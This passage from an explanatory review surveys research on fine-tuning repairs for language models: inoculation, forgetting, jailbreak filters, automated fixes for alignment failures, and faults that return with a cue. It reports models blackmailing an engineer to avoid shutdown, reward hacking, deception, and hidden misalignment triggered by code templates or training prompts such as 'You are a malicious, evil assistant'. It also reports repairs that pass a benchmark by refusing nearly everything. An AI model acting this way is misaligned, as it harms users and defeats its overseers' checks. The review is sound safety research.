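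A third test is to inoculate models of different strength with the same data. In the negation experiment by Geiger, Richardson and Potts, inoculation lowered ESIM's score on the original photo-caption test by 31 points but lowered BERT's by only 0.3. The labels in the two datasets can't have been incompatible, or BERT's score would have dropped sharply too. The comparison doesn't show whether ESIM forgot the original task or lacked a feature it needed to keep the two tasks apart. Mixing photo-caption examples into ESIM's inoculation data would help settle that.

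### Counterfactual tables

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* ran none of these tests, but its scores still give some evidence about the cause of the damage. The paper's original dataset, INFOTABS, has 23,738 pairs, each with a table of facts from Wikipedia and a hypothesis. One table gives 29 March 1979 as the release date of the album *Breakfast in America*, which contradicts the hypothesis that the album came out at the end of 1979.

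RoBERTa can often answer without the table by using facts from pretraining or the wording of the hypothesis. To prevent this, the researchers made counterfactual tables, some of which reverse the correct label. Changing the release month to December, for example, makes the hypothesis about the end of 1979 true. They made a second challenge set by altering the hypotheses instead of the tables. The table below gives RoBERTa's accuracy before and after inoculation with 300 examples of each kind.

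| Test | Dose of counterfactual tables | Dose of altered hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Full original test | 74.88 → 67.34 | 74.88 → 67.24 |
| Sample of original pairs, none neutral | 71.99 → 65.59 | 68.94 → 68.36 |
| Altered pairs with the same label | 69.65 → 74.23 | 69.56 → 66.29 |
| Altered pairs with the opposite label | 44.01 → 52.09 | 51.48 → 57.49 |

The researchers classed both results as Outcome 3. They suggest that RoBERTa exploits patterns in the original data that don't hold in the challenge data, and vice versa. If so, the contradiction is between shortcuts, since a model that read the table without relying on them could do well on both datasets.

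However, much of the damage may have come from a lack of neutral examples. Neither dose contained any, because they were too hard to alter reliably. With altered hypotheses, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on the original entailments and contradictions, but by 7.6 on the full test. About a third of the evaluation pairs are neutral, so if the sample is representative, accuracy on neutral pairs must have dropped by about 22 points. Training on 300 examples with only two labels had probably made the model less likely to predict neutral. Liu and colleagues had warned about skewed labels. Adding neutral pairs to the dose would be an easy fix to try.

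Skewed labels can't fully explain the results with the counterfactual tables, since accuracy on the original entailments and contradictions also fell, by 6.4 points. RoBERTa may have learned something particular to the way those tables were made, because it ended up doing 8.6 points better on counterfactual tables that kept their label than on real ones. If it had just switched from relying on memorized facts to using the tables, it should have done about equally well on both.

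### Choosing examples by how the model learns them

If some challenge examples teach more than others, a smaller dose might close the gap with less damage. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* tried this on Adversarial SQuAD with a small version of ELECTRA. The method has three steps:

1. Train the model on the whole challenge set for five passes, and record its F1 score on each example after each pass.
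2. Calculate how much each example's score varied over the five passes.
3. Return to the original model and fine-tune it for one pass on the examples that varied most.

The method picks examples that the model gets right only some of the time. The model has little to learn from examples it always gets right, and those it always gets wrong may be too hard or mislabelled. The paper compares this method with a random dose and with a dose consisting only of examples with a distracting sentence.

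| Dose | Original SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Same, with sentences shuffled | TriviaQA | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32 | 71.02 | 69.05 | 49.84 | |
| 700 random examples | 84.24 | 81.33 | 73.93 | 48.00 | 67% |
| 700 with distractors | 83.32 | 82.13 | 75.73 | 45.35 | 73% |
| 500 chosen by variation | 83.61 | 83.38 | 76.03 | 46.90 | 81% |

The chosen examples were the smallest dose but closed more of the gap than any other, and part of the improvement remained when the distracting sentence no longer came last. They did less damage than the dose of pure distractors but more than the random dose, both on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, so the paper's claim that they did less damage is only half right. The paper does not describe splitting the challenge set into training and test parts. If the final scores cover all 1,787 examples, the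 model had already trained on 28% of them, or 39% with the larger doses, so some of the improvement could be memorisation.

The comparison between the two larger doses is more useful here because it accidentally tests the effect of mixing in ordinary questions. Only 728 of the 1,787 challenge examples contain a distractor, so a random 700 would include about 285 with a distractor and 415 ordinary questions. This mixture gave 93% of the improvement from distractor examples alone, with about two-thirds of the damage on SQuAD and two-fifths on TriviaQA. At least some of the damage from training on distractor examples alone was therefore avoidable, which suggests forgetting rather than contradiction.

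There is probably some conflict between the datasets as well. SQuAD's question writers often rephrased a sentence from the paragraph, so resemblance to the question is a good clue to where the answer is. In Adversarial SQuAD, the sentence that most resembles the question is often the distractor. A model that reads closely can still answer the questions in both datasets correctly, and Wang and Bansal's varied training came close to producing one.

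### Why some training methods forget less

A question can have many acceptable answers, and which of them a model trains on affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B with different settings, so that a single bad learning rate couldn't decide the result. With reinforcement learning, the model improved on the new task and its scores on unrelated tests barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older skills.

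To find out why, they built a small example in which the tasks can't conflict. They trained a network on pictures of digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how well it still recognised clothes. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct. Suppose the network gives a picture of a 4 a 60% probability of being a 4, 20% of being an 8 and 20% of being a 9. Reinforcement learning can reach a perfect score by dropping the 9 and rescaling the other two to 75% and 25%. Supervised training on the label "0", which is just as correct, moves all the probability to an answer that had 0%.

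Shenfeld and colleagues measure the size of this change by the *KL divergence*

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before fine-tuning and π(y) the probability after it, averaged over inputs from the new task. In the small example, this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, far more than the size of the change in the network's weights did. In the language models it explained 71%. Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore came from training towards answers the model already found likely, not from the reward as such.

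*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference. Supervised fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning also did little damage when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass and trained on the correct ones, but generating them only once, before training, wasn't enough to keep the damage small.

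The explanation is less settled than the basic finding. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that kept more of its old skills after reinforcement learning despite a larger divergence. Supervised fine-tuning isn't always worse than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on answers from a larger Qwen3 model scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. A Gemma model trained on the same answers forgot much more, perhaps because those answers were less like its own.

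The same dose of inoculation data can therefore do more or less damage depending on who wrote the answers. Varying the style of the answers may not help. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found that a mixture of styles was still far worse than answers close to the model's own. Natural language inference leaves less room for improvement because each pair has a single right label.

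### Correct examples applied in the wrong place

A model can also get worse at an old task by applying a new lesson too widely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 question-answer pairs on subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models about gender equality among people. Another language model judged whether each answer was *misaligned*, meaning that it conflicted with accepted values, for example by recommending discrimination.

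| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Sharing research data and code | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Every training answer was appropriate to its own question, so the old and new examples don't contradict each other. A model that distinguishes cattle from job applicants can answer both appropriately.

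Forgetting is a poor explanation too. If fine-tuning had erased the models' general sense of what is acceptable, they should have got worse on every topic. But the models trained on animal breeding did only slightly worse on privacy in most cases, and their scores on three general safety tests barely changed. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the privacy training didn't reliably help, though such examples should have refreshed a forgotten skill. Adding 50 good answers about users' privacy brought misalignment back to its original level.

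The success of those 50 examples is only weak evidence against forgetting, because forgotten skills can also return after a little retraining, as Chen, Razin and colleagues point out. Bakman and colleagues found stronger evidence inside the models. They measured how fine-tuning had shifted the models' internal representations of the training questions, then added the same shift to the original models' representations of the test questions. This made misaligned answers significantly more common than adding a random shift did. The original models had forgotten nothing, so the shift must have introduced the unwanted behaviour. The representations of the training and test questions were also very similar before fine-tuning, which would explain why training on one affected answers to the other.

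These rates don't measure how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording them reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The effect also appeared with an existing dataset, Dolly. Models trained on 391 Dolly examples about choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid, gave more discriminatory answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

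Overgeneralisation may also explain the damage from the numerical reasoning set in 2019. If the models applied their new labels for "more than" and "less than" to MultiNLI, their new errors should be concentrated in pairs with those phrases, whereas general forgetting would spread the errors more widely. The privacy result also suggests that adding ordinary MultiNLI pairs with "more than" or "less than" to the dose should prevent this better than adding a random selection of MultiNLI pairs.

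## Whether repairs reach cases outside the training examples

Developers repair faults in current language models much as Liu and colleagues inoculated ESIM, by training the finished model on good answers to the kind of prompt it handles badly. Training on 50 privacy answers, which undid the damage in the context-confusion study, was a small repair of this kind. A repair usually improves the score on the test that exposed the fault, but a better score is compatible with three different outcomes.

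| Result | Prompts like the repair data | Other prompts that used to cause the fault | Prompts with a particular cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is gone | Good answers | Good answers | Good answers |
| It is gone only near the repair data | Good answers | Bad answers | Either |
| It is hidden | Good answers | Good answers | Bad answers |

Testing on a held-out variant can distinguish the first two results. But a model with a hidden fault may also pass that test, because it misbehaves only when something in the prompt, such as a code template, resembles data from its earlier training.

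### Filters built from a few known cases

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, noted that attackers had broken many new defences within hours of their release. They proposed watching for successful jailbreaks and repairing the system after seeing only a few. The repair goes into a filter, a separate classifier that checks each request before the model answers it. Their best version worked as follows:

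1. Collect one or more successful jailbreaks from each of six known strategies.
2. Have a language model write variants of each one that keep its style but change the harmful aim, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Fine-tune the filter on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and a set of ordinary requests.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that it blocks about as many ordinary requests as before.

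Given one observed example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of new attempts by 99.6% when they used the same strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions. Both figures are averages over three older models, including GPT-4o.

Most of the benefit depended on the generated variants. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when the filter trained on the full number of variants. Peng and colleagues repeated examples in the smaller datasets to make up the difference in size, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Wang and Bansal had found a similar result when they varied the position of distracting sentences.

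Another of the defences had a language model write text patterns that match known jailbreaks. After one example per strategy, it reduced successful attacks more than fifteenfold on the original strategies, but it did much worse on the altered versions. Fixed text patterns capture little beyond an attack's template, while the fine-tuned filter evidently learned something broader.

It is less clear how far the filter's protection extends beyond its training examples. The altered jailbreaks were new versions of the six strategies in the training data, so the benchmark did not test the filter on a strategy it had never seen. The ordinary requests used for training and testing also came from the same collection. Peng and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the filter blocked so few of them, so it might block more harmless requests of other kinds. And since the model behind the filter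 doesn't change, a jailbreak that gets past the filter is as likely to work as before.

### Ten faults and a hidden benchmark for each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether repairs reach less familiar cases, including a different family of jailbreaks. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the repairs and tried them on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could not use a stronger model to write the training data.

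The ten faults were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in text the model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how someone measures success) and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The score for one benchmark was

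closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

This is the share of the gap closed, where the gap is measured to a perfect score instead of to the score on an original test set. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these n shares, which is the nth root of their product. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

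One benchmark for each fault stayed hidden from the agents. It had to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones but come from a different distribution. For example, a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies when instructed to may do so for different reasons, so a repair for one shouldn't count as a failure if it doesn't fix the other.

| Fault | Benchmarks the agents worked on | Hidden benchmark | Main difference |
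|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Mostly choices in text-adventure games | Other games from the same collection | Scenario |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources | Domain |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in text | Instructions hidden in what an agent's tools return | Domain and format |
| Jailbreaks | Two existing collections | A different family of jailbreaks, graded differently | Domain |

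For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also improved the model on the hidden one. This is a good result, but the ten tests vary in difficulty. Moving to another game from the same collection is a much smaller step than moving from plain text to an agent with tools.

The researchers also ran open-ended audits with a tool called Petri, in which a language model makes up new scenarios and talks with the model under test for up to five turns. A judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every fault and conversation length. The same methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

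The top-ranked method for repairing deception reduced the problem in the audits but did not eliminate it. It averaged 5.7, against 8.1 for one of the least successful methods. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, so the top method's additional gains on the benchmarks did not carry over to open conversation. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the top method 2.1. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that four methods for each of two faults are too few to explain this pattern.

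### What happened with only one benchmark

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on one of the two other benchmarks. On the other, it made the model worse (−11.9%).

The researchers repeated this with three separate benchmarks for jailbreaks and similar harmful requests, assigning a team of eight agents to each. A typical agent closed 69% of the gap on one benchmark, 24% on another and 79% on the third. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't worked on, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these repairs would have appeared to close the gap by the 2019 criteria, even though almost none of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks.

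A method could also easily improve its score on a single benchmark by refusing everything. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too often closed 80.1% of the gap, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6%. Some rejected methods left a model answering only 6% of harmless requests, when the researchers required at least 58%.

One agent's method for reducing deception shows how training data can rule out such a crude solution. The model knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it went along with prompts that falsely claimed it was Sydney. Training only on corrections could teach the model to ignore any text accompanying a question, including legitimate instructions. The agent therefore paired prompts that were identical except that one contained a false claim and the other a true one. The model had to correct the false claim and agree with the true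 one, so it had to judge whether each claim was true.

Even with several benchmarks, the repairs lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten faults, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points on this test, so it ruled out a collapse but not moderate damage.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought that version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The early version had already been trained on some alignment data, so the new examples may have drawn out good behaviour it could already produce. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve scores on this kind of audit, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases than the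 hidden benchmarks are.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

Anthropic met the same problem when repairing its own models. Its *Agentic misalignment* placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal only by causing harm. The models often chose the harmful action, for instance blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) then compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better.

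The first and most direct repair was to generate many dilemmas similar to those in the test and train the model on its own answers, leaving out those in which it chose the harmful option. This had surprisingly little effect. The training worked much better when the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation.

In the conversations of a third dataset, which was quite different from the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. The table gives the rate of misaligned behaviour averaged over three of the fictional scenarios. A token is a word or part of a word.

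| Training data | Amount | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind, in a larger dataset | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to a user with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of the answers | | 19% |

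Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did better on Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which covers other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas, so Sonnet's training seems to have mostly fixed its behavior in situations similar to the training examples.

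The subject of the conversations can't explain this success alone. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character, the advice data lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the data works because it teaches ethical reasoning. Their results fit this explanation, but the rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways, and removing the whole step doesn't show which change mattered.

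They also concluded that the original fault was a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools, while the fictional scenarios required a model to act with tools. When they added descriptions of tools to existing chat exercises, misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were no use for the requests. This result would be expected if the model had learned good behaviour but not that it also applied when tools were available.

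An earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide between chat and tasks with tools. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's models learned reward hacking and became misaligned in other ways as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic tasks, so the repair would have looked successful in an evaluation limited to chat.

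### Faults that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues studied what remains after such repairs in more detail. They started from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, GPT-4o trained on answers containing insecure code also starts giving dangerous advice and expressing extreme political views. Researchers usually test for this with eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck.

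In their simplest experiment, every fish recipe in the training data contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers changed the questions to mention the sea or fishing, it gave some misaligned answers. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% for one about being bored on a fishing trip.

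Neither question asks for a recipe, so the model had learned more than to poison fish dishes. It had learned a broader tendency to give bad answers and connected it with the sea. No fish recipe in the data was safe, so nothing contradicted that connection. The safe recipes made the model look good on ordinary questions but did not correct its behaviour in the context where the fault arose.

The researchers then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions both normally and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string in a code template.

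| Share of insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, with template | GPT-4.1, with template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the template, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. With the template, reducing the share of bad examples from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's behaviour. On some questions, adding more insecure code lowered the rate. A developer who saw only the ordinary test results would not have seen these effects.

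Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model's misalignment rate on the ordinary questions was 0% or 0.1% (the paper reports both figures). With the code template, it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

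The overall rate with the template was 0.41%, which would be about 1.6% on each of those two questions if they account for all of it. This repair removed most of the fault even in the context of code, although the helpful conversations contained no such template. Catastrophic forgetting of the bad behavior may have helped. A hidden fault remained, but it was far weaker than after mixing.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data makes bad behaviour more likely in general, and also more likely in contexts like the training data. The repairs mostly reverse the general increase. If this is right, repair data should include good answers in the context where the fault arose, such as secure code in the same template. The privacy answers in the context-confusion study were of this kind.

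### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent the fault from spreading when training data contain an unwanted behaviour that the developer can't easily remove. The developer trains the model with an instruction that asks for the behaviour or makes it acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely, training should have less effect on how the model behaves without it.

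The method works well on ordinary tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction used in training can become a cue for misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Misaligned answers to the training instruction alone would prove little, because it asks for them. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not show this problem under the same harmless instructions.

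In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt used that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models gave that name in at most 1% of answers when tested without an instruction.

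When the training instruction was restored, the rate of the behaviour was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked, much higher than without any attempt to prevent it. Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could also bring the behaviour back, so the models seem to have responded partly to the instruction's wording and not only to its meaning. However, the results varied greatly between models. A different training instruction suppressed the behaviour in every run, and only very similar instructions brought it back.

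These experiments mostly trained models on answers they hadn't written themselves. Anthropic's production training uses reinforcement learning, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering and learns from its own answers. To get closer to this, the researchers trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. They instructed the models to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully, so misaligned answers to the eight open questions violated the instruction.

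| Model and training answers | Misaligned with the training instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answers from Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers Qwen wrote without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers Qwen wrote after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the same answers with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved the rate, and similar or opposite instructions no longer caused any misalignment. But a further experiment found no substantial improvement for Qwen3-32B. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but most of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the reasoning text, so the answers or their format must also have mattered.

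MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and the company has started using it to train Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, those tests did not include the training instruction. The tests therefore show that the method improves behaviour in ordinary conditions, but not how the model behaves when a prompt resembles that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so the rates they found may be higher than those in production models.

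### What a convincing test would include

A test of a repair needs enough answers to catch a rare fault. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each answer, independently, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, a tester needs about

n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

answers. For the 0.41% that remained in GPT-4o, this is about 730. With only 100 answers, the tester would miss the fault two times out of three. More answers help only if the prompts can bring it out, and no number of ordinary questions would have revealed the effect of the code template.

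Some of the prompts should therefore present new scenarios, and others should test for the same fault in another subject or in a task with tools. Open conversations are also necessary. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed suspicious examples from a real training dataset. This usually improved results on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, but an audit using open conversations showed little benefit. They also warn that developers who keep adding safety training after each failure can fit the model to the tests that detect failures.

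It might be possible to estimate how a model behaves in some domains without testing them all. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 2.3% at −2. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects but were often similar across models. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time on the training subject would do so 31% of the time on the new one. If the first rate were only 2.3%, the second would be 4.5%, so the model would look safer on the training subject than it was elsewhere. The formula comes from models that were learning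 bad behaviour, and nobody should assume that it holds after a repair. A hidden fault could easily break it.

To look for hidden faults, testers should add cues from each stage of the model's training to otherwise ordinary questions. These cues include the format of any data known to be bad, any inoculation prompt, and instructions that resemble or contradict that prompt. Testers should also give the same prompts to a model that never trained on the bad data, to check whether the prompts alone cause misbehaviour. The test should also include enough harmless requests to detect a drop of a few percentage points in performance on them.

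The whole test should be repeated after any later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements from documents and stories lasted through reinforcement learning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their repairs survive extensive training on other tasks.

The test itself also needs checking, for example by running it on a model with a known hidden fault, much as researchers use password-locked models to check methods for revealing abilities. The models trained on fish recipes would be good candidates, but the testers shouldn't know about the fish. If they find the fault only after someone tells them what to look for, a clean result on another model would be weak evidence that it has no hidden fault. Outside testers of a real model usually don't know what to look for, and Dubiński and colleagues think they are unlikely to guess the right cues without access to the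 training data.
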